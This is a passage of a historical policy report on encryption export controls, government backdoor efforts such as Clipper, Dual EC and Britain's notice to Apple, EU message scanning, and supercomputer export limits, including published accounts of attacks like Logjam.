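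*Junger* binds federal courts in only four states, and the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, so it is not a precedent. The cases therefore left open whether the government may require a licence to publish source code and how much protection object code has. Lawyers now face similar questions about model weights.

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, a 2003 blog post, argues that the courts never settled whether the export rules were lawful because the government relaxed them whenever a court looked likely to strike them down. The timing fits, since the move to the Commerce Department coincided with a ruling against the State Department's rules, and the 2000 regulations arrived before the larger panel could hear Bernstein's case. But Congress and the software industry also pressured officials, so the lawsuits probably explain only part of the change.

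### Foreign products and lost sales

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Kehl and colleagues cite a George Washington University survey, published in June 1999, that found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. It also found that these products were, on average, about as good as American ones.

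This is strong evidence that a determined buyer could get encryption without American help. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, who mostly relied on whatever encryption came with their browser or email program. The leading browsers were American, so for them the export versions mattered more than the number of companies selling alternatives.

Estimates of lost sales are less reliable. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, projected that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That range is wide, and the institute was hardly neutral, since it had joined a brief supporting Bernstein in court. The controls also ended too soon for anyone to check the projection. In a 1996 report, the Commerce Department and the NSA predicted that exports could rise significantly without the limits, so American companies probably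 lost some business, though nobody knows how much.

Kehl and colleagues also credit the end of the controls with helping the internet economy take off. Bernstein doubts this, although he spent years fighting the controls. Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. He argues that weak encryption made online shopping less secure but did not stop it from growing.

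### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

The controls did their clearest damage through technical standards. Netscape's Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the forerunner of TLS, included "export" options so that American software could communicate with foreign computers with limited security. These options set a 512-bit limit on the numbers that two computers used to agree on a key. A 512-bit number used this way provides much less security than its length suggests, because mathematical shortcuts are far faster than trying every possibility.

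Many servers still supported the export options in 2015, when researchers found two ways to exploit them. Both required an attacker who could intercept and alter traffic between a browser and a website. In the first, called FREAK, the attacker asked the server for a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug made some browsers accept it although they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could crack the key in several hours and reuse it until the server generated another, typically when it restarted.

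The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how it works against Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection:

1. The browser asks for ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for the export version.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit prime number with its digital signature. The signature does not cover which version the server chose, so the attacker can present the reply as an ordinary one, and the browser accepts it.
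3. The attacker calculates the server's secret number from the reply, works out the session key and forges the message that completes the connection. After that the attacker can read and change everything the two computers send.

The third step was fast enough only because the attacker could do most of the calculation in advance and reuse it. That part depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same one. The researchers spent about a week on this preliminary work for each of the two most common primes. They used spare time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for the first part and a cluster of 36 computers for the rest. They could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. According to a later version of *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, better software and hardware had cut the preliminary work to about two days by 2017.

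The researchers also scanned the web in March 2015 to see how many sites were at risk. Among the million most popular domains, about 539,000 offered HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and 8.4% of those, or roughly 45,000 sites, supported the export version of Diffie-Hellman. About 82% of the vulnerable sites used the same prime, which came with the popular web server Apache. The main browsers responded by refusing the short primes that the export version used.

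Kehl and colleagues call FREAK and Logjam a direct result of the split between domestic and export encryption. The weak options would not have existed without the controls, but the industry had fifteen years to remove them after the rules changed, and Apache did not introduce its 512-bit prime until 2005. Adrian and colleagues explain that many servers still supported the options for compatibility with old software, and that people considered this safe because modern browsers did not request them.

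Mobile phones had the same problem, although European export restrictions were involved as well as American ones. The GSM standard included a fairly strong cipher, A5/1, and a deliberately weaker one, A5/2, for use in countries that Western governments did not trust with A5/1. Researchers broke A5/2 soon after its design became public in 1999. In 2003 three Israeli cryptographers showed that A5/2 also endangered calls encrypted with A5/1. Phones used the same key with both ciphers, so an attacker with a fake base station could briefly switch a phone to A5/2, recover the key in less than a second, and use it to decrypt those calls. Customers were at risk even in countries whose networks had never used A5/2. The standard did not bar A5/2 from new phones until 2007.

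People could find out that a 40-bit browser was weak, but they had no reason to suspect the same of GEA-1, a cipher for early mobile internet connections that had a 64-bit key. In 2021, Christof Beierle and colleagues showed that an unusual interaction between the cipher's parts reduced its real strength to 40 bits. At the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, that cut the time needed to break it from six and a half years to 12 seconds. The researchers generated a million random variants of the design and found none nearly as weak, so they concluded that the flaw was deliberate. The European standards body responsible for GEA-1 acknowledged that export rules had limited its strength.

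### Did the controls buy time?

Most histories of the export controls, including the one by Kehl and colleagues, treat them as a failure, but they may have partly succeeded. The NSA's deputy director told the court in Karn's case that the spread of encryption products "will make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to deny" the United States important information. The government was not trying to keep encryption from every foreigner forever, so keeping strong encryption out of the products most foreigners used, even for a few years, would have done some of what the NSA wanted.

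There is reasonable evidence that the export restrictions delayed the use of strong encryption abroad. Bernstein writes that 95% of SSL connections in the late 1990s used RSA keys limited to 512 bits. Academic researchers first publicly broke a key of that size in 1999, after several months of work, and an agency with the NSA's budget could probably have done so earlier. Americans could download a version of Netscape's browser with 128-bit encryption from 1996, but most foreigners had to wait about four more years, until 2000, except when they connected to certain banks.

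Careful users could get strong encryption while the controls were still in force. They could use PGP, buy a foreign product, or install Fortify, a free Australian program that restored 128-bit encryption to the export version of Netscape's browser. Terrorists and foreign governments with secrets to protect had more reason than most people to do so. This evidence fits Vermeer's judgement that the controls slowed the spread of encryption without stopping determined users.

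Any useful intelligence gained through the controls would have been secret, which weakens the Economic Strategy Institute's claim that they had "no discernible impact on national security". The panel that wrote the National Research Council's 1996 report was better placed to judge, because most of its members had security clearances and heard classified briefings. The panel opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and wanted the export controls relaxed, but it advised against abolishing them, so its members evidently thought the controls still had some value.

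It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused, because RSA's American patent lasted until September 2000, encryption slowed the servers of the time, and few customers asked for it. Most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than a decade after the controls ended. Even without the controls, the NSA would probably have been able to read much of what it could read in the 1990s.

The NSA had other ways to read foreign messages. In 1970 it and the CIA had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold sabotaged cipher machines to governments. After the controls ended, the NSA worked for a decade on breaking common forms of internet encryption. In a 2010 presentation, which Bernstein quotes on cr.yp.to, its British counterpart, GCHQ, reported that "vast amounts" of encrypted data that the agencies had previously discarded were now exploitable. The agencies had evidently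 lost a good deal of intelligence to encryption in the meantime, which suggests that delaying its spread had been of some use to them.

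## What happened when governments tried to set the design of encryption?

Export limits on key length restricted who could get strong encryption from American companies, but they did not require anyone to build in access for the police. From 1993 the US government tried to get manufacturers to design their products so that officials could read encrypted messages. Congress never passed a design mandate like CALEA for encryption, so officials relied on government purchasing, export favours and influence over technical standards. Britain has since given its ministers the legal power to require such designs.

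### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. In a classified report that year, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would give criminals "an electronic sanctuary" (quoted in Jarvis and Martin, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*). The FBI wanted to ban any encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. The Clinton administration took a milder approach, announcing in April 1993 the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. AT&T agreed to use it in place of DES.

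The chip's cipher, Skipjack, had 80-bit keys. At the speed of the machine that broke DES in 1998, trying every Skipjack key would take more than 400,000 years. The NSA kept the design secret until 1998 but let five outside cryptographers examine it, and they found no weakness.

Officials did not need a weakness, because each chip had a serial number and a permanent key of its own, and the government kept a copy of that key. It split the copy into two numbers. One went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the other to an office in the Treasury. Neither number revealed anything about the key without the other. A call then worked as follows:

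1. The two telephones agreed on a new *session key*, and their chips used it to encrypt the conversation.
2. The sender's chip also transmitted a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the session key in encrypted form.
3. The receiving chip checked the field and refused to decrypt the call if the field was invalid.
4. Police with a court order recorded the call. They opened the outer layer of the field with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number.
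5. They took the serial number to the two agencies, combined the two numbers into the chip's permanent key, and used it to recover the session key.

The field had 128 bits:

| Contents | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key | 80 bits | Lets officials decrypt the call |
| Serial number | 32 bits | Tells officials which permanent key to ask for |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false field |

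Because the chip's key was permanent, officials who had obtained it could in principle decrypt any call from that chip, including calls from before the court order, and only procedural rules prevented this.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the system. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. In Blaze's tests on a related card for computers, finding such a field took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then communicate with an unmodified device using Skipjack encryption, while the police got a field with no usable key.

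The flaw did not help outsiders listen to calls, and 42 minutes is a long time to wait before a telephone conversation. The NSA replied that people who wanted to avoid government access would probably choose simpler methods. This was true, and it was the main weakness of a voluntary scheme, since a careful criminal could buy a different product.

### Purchases and export favours

The scheme was voluntary mainly because no law restricted encryption inside the United States, and Congress was unlikely to pass one. Legislators introduced bills on both sides throughout the mid-1990s, but none became law. But the administration could decide what its own agencies bought. It made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994, and the Justice Department ordered several thousand of AT&T's devices. The administration hoped government orders would make the chip cheap and common, so that most people, including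 most criminals, would use it without much thought.

The administration's other incentive was export licences. It promised easy licensing for Clipper products while restricting rival products of similar strength. After the chip failed to sell, the administration used the same incentive to promote key recovery. According to Jarvis and Martin, the export permissions of late 1996 lasted only six months at a time, so a company that made no progress on key recovery could lose its foreign sales. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and the alliance eventually had more than fifty members. Some may have joined mainly to avoid refusing the government outright. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, belonged to the alliance when he wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

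In effect, these measures regulated the technology itself for exporters, but Americans who sold only at home could ignore them. They are therefore mixed evidence for the view that American law regulates uses. The government wanted to control the design of encryption but never got the authority to do so directly.

### Why key escrow failed

Historians disagree about what ended the policy. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin think technical criticism had at most a minor effect, because the government was still promoting key escrow three years later. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kehl and colleagues are writing about the chip and Jarvis and Martin about the whole policy.

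Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from government, industry and the privacy movement, and tested four explanations: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, the lawsuits over export controls, the deadlock in Congress, and companies' fear of losing foreign customers. Most interviewees favoured the last explanation. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He also recalled that policy papers for the President never mentioned the lawsuits. PGP did not worry policymakers much because most people found it too hard to use.

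Foreign governments strengthened the companies' argument. In 1997 the OECD, a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it that October. Few foreign companies would have wanted products whose keys the American authorities could obtain, and without an international agreement there was no obvious way to reassure them.

This is probably the best explanation available, but the evidence is limited. Only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to an interview, and some had reason to exaggerate their own influence. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, unlike the others, thought the court rulings were the main cause. Nobody tested the commercial argument either. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, suggested that a Turkish customer's keys could have stayed in Turkey, subject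 to Turkish courts, but said "nobody looked too closely" at whether foreigners would accept such products.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

A government can also influence encryption through technical standards. US agencies have to follow NIST's cryptographic standards, and many private companies choose to. NIST consults the NSA when it writes them. In 2006 NIST approved several methods of generating random numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. Encryption programs make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

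Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an *elliptic curve*, a curve with a rule for adding its points together. Adding P to itself *s* times gives the point *s*P. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*P to *s*.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it calculates *s*Q and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits. It then calculates *s*P, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* such that P = *e*Q. That person can take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to find *s*Q, and multiply it by *e*:

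*e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P

This reveals the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will produce until it receives fresh randomness.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew *e*, because a rigged pair of points looks like any other pair. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that memos from Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The newspaper did not publish them, and Jarvis and Martin still call the sabotage "alleged", though *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats it as established. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC within days of the report and formally removed it from the standard in 2015.

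Dual EC was slow, so engineers had little reason to choose it. But it was the default in BSAFE, a set of encryption tools that RSA sold to other software companies. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. If the report is right, the NSA again used purchasing to influence a product's design, but this time customers did not know that the government had a backdoor.

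Intruders later took advantage of Dual EC in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, which used the generator with a different Q. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls, and outside researchers discovered that the intruders had replaced Juniper's Q about three years earlier. The intruders could choose a Q whose secret number they knew, so they could decrypt private connections passing through the firewalls without the NSA's secret number.

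### The unexplained seeds

Dual EC also made people more suspicious of the NSA's earlier contributions. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which websites and software companies use to prove their identity. Each curve came from a *seed*, a number that a hash function turned into one of the curve's parameters. The NSA had supplied the seeds and never explained how it chose them.

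Nobody can predict a hash function's output, so the NSA could not have designed a weak curve and then found a seed to match. But if it knew of a weakness that others had missed, it could have tried seeds until one produced a vulnerable curve. The best available explanation of the seeds' origin was innocent but hard to check. Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had reportedly hashed a joke sentence about deserving a raise and then forgotten the wording.

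Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. One of the company's AI models had worked this out. Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a generator started early on 16 August 1997.

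This leaves very little room for a backdoor. Valsorda estimates that even an agency free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998 would have had about a billion (2^30) seeds to choose from. If a secret weakness affected one curve in a trillion, the chance of finding a vulnerable one among a billion would be about one in a thousand. The NSA skipped about half of the usable seeds for no clear reason, but Valsorda's estimate allows for that.

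The curves were therefore almost certainly sound, and most specialists already trusted them. But Valsorda thinks years of speculation damaged confidence in good cryptography. The NSA could have avoided this by recording how it chose the seeds.

### Britain's secret notices to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers can give a telecommunications company a *technical capability notice*. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. This help can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company needs the minister's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

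Like CALEA, this is a design mandate. But CALEA lists its required capabilities in a public statute and applies to carriers generally, while a British notice can impose a secret requirement on a single company. Outside cryptographers cannot check a secret notice for flaws like the one they found in Clipper.

The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. By default Apple holds the keys to users' backups and photos, so it can decrypt them for the police. With the setting on, the keys for most data exist only on the user's devices. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected this way anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering the setting to British users that February and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance.

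The American government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

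On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The government had argued that confirmation would harm national security, but officials had apparently already been briefing newspapers about the matter. The judges kept the notice's contents secret and expect to consider whether it is lawful at a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the act lets ministers regulate its security features at all.

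For now, British users who never turned the setting on cannot do so. Those who already use it will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had set no deadline by late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). As far as outsiders can tell, Apple has not built a new way into its encryption. It complied, at least in part, by withdrawing the product, so British users lost a protection that users elsewhere still have.

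### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online that critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order a messaging service to search for abuse material, even if the service used *end-to-end encryption*. Because this encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, the service would probably have had to run the search on users' phones, a method called *client-side scanning*. The phone would check each picture before encrypting it and report any match.

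This plan would leave the cipher intact but take away the privacy it gives users. In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, replies that matching pictures against a list of known images is effective and protects privacy.

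Looking for new images, or for adults grooming children, is harder because software has to judge material that no one has reviewed. If it wrongly flagged one innocent message in 10,000, a service carrying a billion messages a day would produce 100,000 false reports daily.

The proposal has become much weaker. By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). They still disagreed about voluntary scanning of other messages. The European Parliament wanted to limit searches to known material and to particular suspects, with prior approval. According to a German diplomatic cable, at least nine governments wanted to let companies also look for new images and grooming. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly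 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning.

The negotiators had planned to finish on 8 December, but the talks ended without agreement, Lekander (2026) reported the next day in *EU's Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*. Temporary rules adopted in July remain in force until 3 April 2028. They give companies an exception from privacy law that lets them scan unencrypted messages if they wish, and they do not apply to end-to-end encryption. The EU therefore has no mandate on the design of encrypted messaging.

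The Commission has separate plans for *lawful access*, meaning ways for police with legal authority to obtain readable data. In a June 2025 roadmap, it promised to study technical options for accessing encrypted data and, from 2030, to support better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency. The roadmap has no legal force and does not require companies to change their products.

### What the two sides want to see

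Police and security services argue that encryption should not put evidence beyond the reach of a warrant. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) quotes the British government comparing online data with a home, a parcel or a car, all of which a judge can let the police search. A government spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years and that the encryption notice it received "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

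There is some evidence of what the police lose when messages are encrypted. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse material from American technology companies, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from combining related reports, but the centre also attributed part of it to Meta's decision to encrypt its messages by default. Many reports do not lead to an arrest, but some of the missing ones would have led the police to a child in danger.

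Other figures have been less reliable. The FBI said repeatedly that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI also had few examples of such problems in the 1990s. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that encryption was not causing it much trouble at the time.

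Cryptographers object mainly that an intruder who obtained the same keys or access as the police could use them in the same way. Any store of keys would be a valuable target, and the software needed to use it would be complicated, giving attackers more places to find mistakes. Many modern messaging programs delete each key soon after use, so that a thief who steals a phone's current keys cannot read old messages. Key escrow would require keeping those keys. If Apple can decrypt backups for Britain, it will also find it harder to tell a more repressive government that it cannot do the same.

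The compromise of Juniper's firewalls and the wiretapping of Vodafone Greece are the best evidence for this view. Intruders took over a means of secret access in both cases, but that does not prove every such system will fail. Apple already holds the keys to most ordinary iCloud backups, and millions of people accept that risk.

In 2018 two GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, proposed that messaging companies secretly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation and suppress the usual notice that someone had joined. This would not involve storing keys, and the encryption would work normally, but users could no longer rely on the program to tell them who was reading their messages. Critics also feared that people would stop installing security updates if they thought an update might add a listener.

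Levy and Robinson wanted critics to discuss particular designs as well as the general principle. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), some leading cryptographers had similarly called on governments to publish detailed specifications so that outsiders could look for flaws. A design that survived years of public attack would be good evidence against the cryptographers' position, especially if it also limited abuse by officials and worked across many countries. Britain's secrecy about its notice to Apple prevents that kind of test.

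Police agencies would probably need to see that they could get the same evidence in other ways. They can often learn who contacted whom, find unencrypted copies, or break into a suspect's device. In 2020 French and Dutch police infiltrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 resulting arrests. This is strong evidence that police can sometimes do without a design mandate, but it is less reassuring for a small force with one locked phone, because such operations are expensive and depend on flaws that a company may fix at any time.

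The most useful figure would be the number of cases in which the police had a warrant, needed the content of a message and had no other way to get it. Governments rarely publish that number, so neither side can show how much evidence a design mandate would recover.

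## How did earlier export controls limit computing power?

The United States licensed computer exports according to speed for decades before it did the same with AI chips. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that CoCom kept a common list of controlled goods and that its members could stop one another's exports.

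Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government. Companies could still build computers of any speed.

US decisions on computer exports varied with politics. The Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several sales of powerful computers, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

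Personal computers made such broad controls impractical. Manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed models such as the IBM PC-XT from control. Officials concentrated instead on supercomputers. Japan had begun to make these too, so in 1984 it agreed with the United States to coordinate exports. For seven years the two governments kept a list of the roughly ten fastest models.

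Many foreign buyers had to accept safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it. These conditions regulated how the computer was used, while the licence requirement regulated the technology itself. Such conditions could also backfire. India installed an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting in 1986, under conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Partly for that reason, Indian engineers built their own machines from processors already on the open market. By 1992 they had one with a peak speed about nine times that of the original Cray-1.

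### A thousandfold rise in the limit

In June 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure of speed, *composite theoretical performance* (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated it from a computer's hardware, without running any program. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and the others at three-quarters:

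CTP = P₁ + 0.75 × (P₂ + P₃ + …)

Four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each therefore made a computer of 3,250 MTOPS.

In 1991 the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer as any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and in January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer without a licence to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan. Tier 2, which covered much of Latin America, Asia and Africa, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Sales to Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, were essentially banned. Exporters also needed a licence for a computer of any speed if they knew the buyer would use it to develop weapons of mass destruction.

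The table shows how the limit changed for countries such as Russia and China. The first two figures define a supercomputer, though slower machines could still need an ordinary licence. The later figures are the speeds above which a company needed an individual licence. From 1999, the dates are when the President announced the changes, some of which took effect months later.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
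|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in less than eleven years, doubling about every 13 months on average. After August 2000, it no longer depended on whether the buyer was military, so the rule focused more purely on the technology.

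### Why ordinary computers kept catching up

The limit had to rise because cheaper and more common machines were reaching the same speed. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the controls because the company's workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers, now counted as supercomputers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Eight years earlier, many of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

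Manufacturers had also begun to put many ordinary processors into one machine. In 1995 a customer could buy a small version of a Silicon Graphics server that was below the limit, then add processor boards to raise it well above the limit. The customer could do this without the manufacturer's help, so the manufacturer might never find out. Several thousand of these servers were already in use, and dealers had sold many of them.

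A *cluster*, a group of separate computers that share a task over a network, was even harder to control. Users could build one from standard workstations, ordinary network equipment and free software from the internet, none of which needed a licence.

### A test for choosing the limit

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on fast computers made sense only under three conditions. Important military work had to require such computers, hostile countries had to have the skills to use them, and governments had to be able to control who got them. The study turned the first and third conditions into numbers:

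- The *lower bound* is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control, or that the restricted countries can make for themselves, whichever is faster. A limit below this burdens sellers without denying anyone computing power.
- The *upper bound* is the lowest speed above the lower bound that important military work needs. A limit above this gives away something worth protecting.

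If there is no gap between the two, no limit makes sense.

The researchers judged that, in June 1995, the fastest computers that export controls could not effectively restrict were servers like those from Silicon Graphics, at about 4,200 MTOPS. Russia, China and India had built nothing faster. To find the upper bound, the researchers looked at about 600 American military research and testing applications. Many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray, and a country could design a working nuclear weapon with computers that the controls could not restrict. But one group of applications, including some radar imaging and the development of underwater sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

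A sensible limit therefore lay between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The limit in force was 1,500, well below that range. The researchers saw little reason to choose the bottom of the range, because few applications fell between 4,000 and 7,000 and the lower bound was rising. They expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

The administration drew on this study for its 1996 reform. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS passed the test at first, but it stayed in place until 1999, about two years after the lower bound was expected to exceed it. The military limit of 2,000 MTOPS failed the test from the start.

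The test gives a clear answer only if people agree on what is uncontrollable. The researchers assumed that a server became uncontrollable two years after its launch, but acknowledged that one year might be more realistic for some models. They also mostly left clusters out of the lower bound, and critics of the controls later made clusters their main argument.

### What the reviewers found

The 1996 reform left exporters to judge whether a buyer was military. Licence applications fell from 459 in the 1995 fiscal year to 125 in 1997, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some exporters judged badly or evaded the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence, and a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems reportedly sold a machine to a Chinese military research institute. Sun's computer came back to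 the United States in 1997. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre.

Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Congress also required officials to inspect the computers after delivery. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind, and the Chinese authorities had refused them access to some advanced machines.

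In October 2000, the Commerce Department called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level" (Federal Register, 2000). Two months later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole system ineffective. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy.

That comparison is strong evidence about raw speed but weaker evidence about military usefulness. Goodman and colleagues had found that the links between clustered workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. This hardly mattered for image analysis, where each machine can work alone, but it slowed weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange results. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build.

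The government could also raise the limit too soon. It justified the 190,000 MTOPS limit partly by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available. Only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server, IT World Canada reported. GAO also repeatedly found that presidents had not told Congress about all the military uses of the computers they were freeing from controls, though the law required them to.

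By 2001 GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank had all recommended abandoning MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (April 2006) replaced it with *adjusted peak performance*, which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second (teraflops). The formula multiplies the speed of *vector* processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9, and that of other processors by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector supercomputer needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and a machine built from other processors needed one above 2.5.

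The weights favoured common hardware and kept the controls on specialised machines, which governments could track more easily. The Bureau also considered that China already had fast clusters of ordinary computers. GAO (2006) calculated that 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Bureau raised the limit again in 2011.

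### Delay and a record of buyers

As with encryption, the controls could be useful even if some determined buyers got around them. Goodman and colleagues argued that the United States gained when its adversaries had to spend more time and money on computers and do without the maker's training and support. They estimated that engineers in restricted countries who built computers from Western processors would be at least several months behind American companies, and probably years behind for the most advanced systems. That delay also had other causes, such as poor access to chip makers' technical information.

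The usefulness of a delay depends on how quickly computers become obsolete. The Defense Department told GAO in 2006 that computers lasted three to six years, so many already exported were losing value. GAO replied that a machine too old for the American government might still be useful to another country's military. That seems right, because many weapons needed little computing power.

A licence requirement also made sellers find out who their customers were. From 1996 American manufacturers had to keep records of every buyer of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. By March 1997 they had recorded 1,437 exports of such machines, including 47 to China and 10 to Russia. Investigators could start from these records, although they could not learn from them what a computer was doing or whether its owner had resold it. Having such records is the best defence of a limit that fails the test, and Goodman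 and colleagues accepted that a low limit might help draw attention to particular sales.

### When the controls worked

The controls worked best during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found few cases from that period of hostile countries secretly acquiring Western supercomputers, though others may have gone undetected. The Soviet Union clearly lacked fast machines of its own. The most powerful computer it put into series production in the 1980s had a peak speed of 94 million calculations per second, compared with 160 million for the American Cray-1 of 1976. The Soviet Union could not build better computers because its chip industry was weak, and it did not buy them partly because of the export controls.

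The machines themselves made this possible:

| | Cold War supercomputer | Multiprocessor server, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
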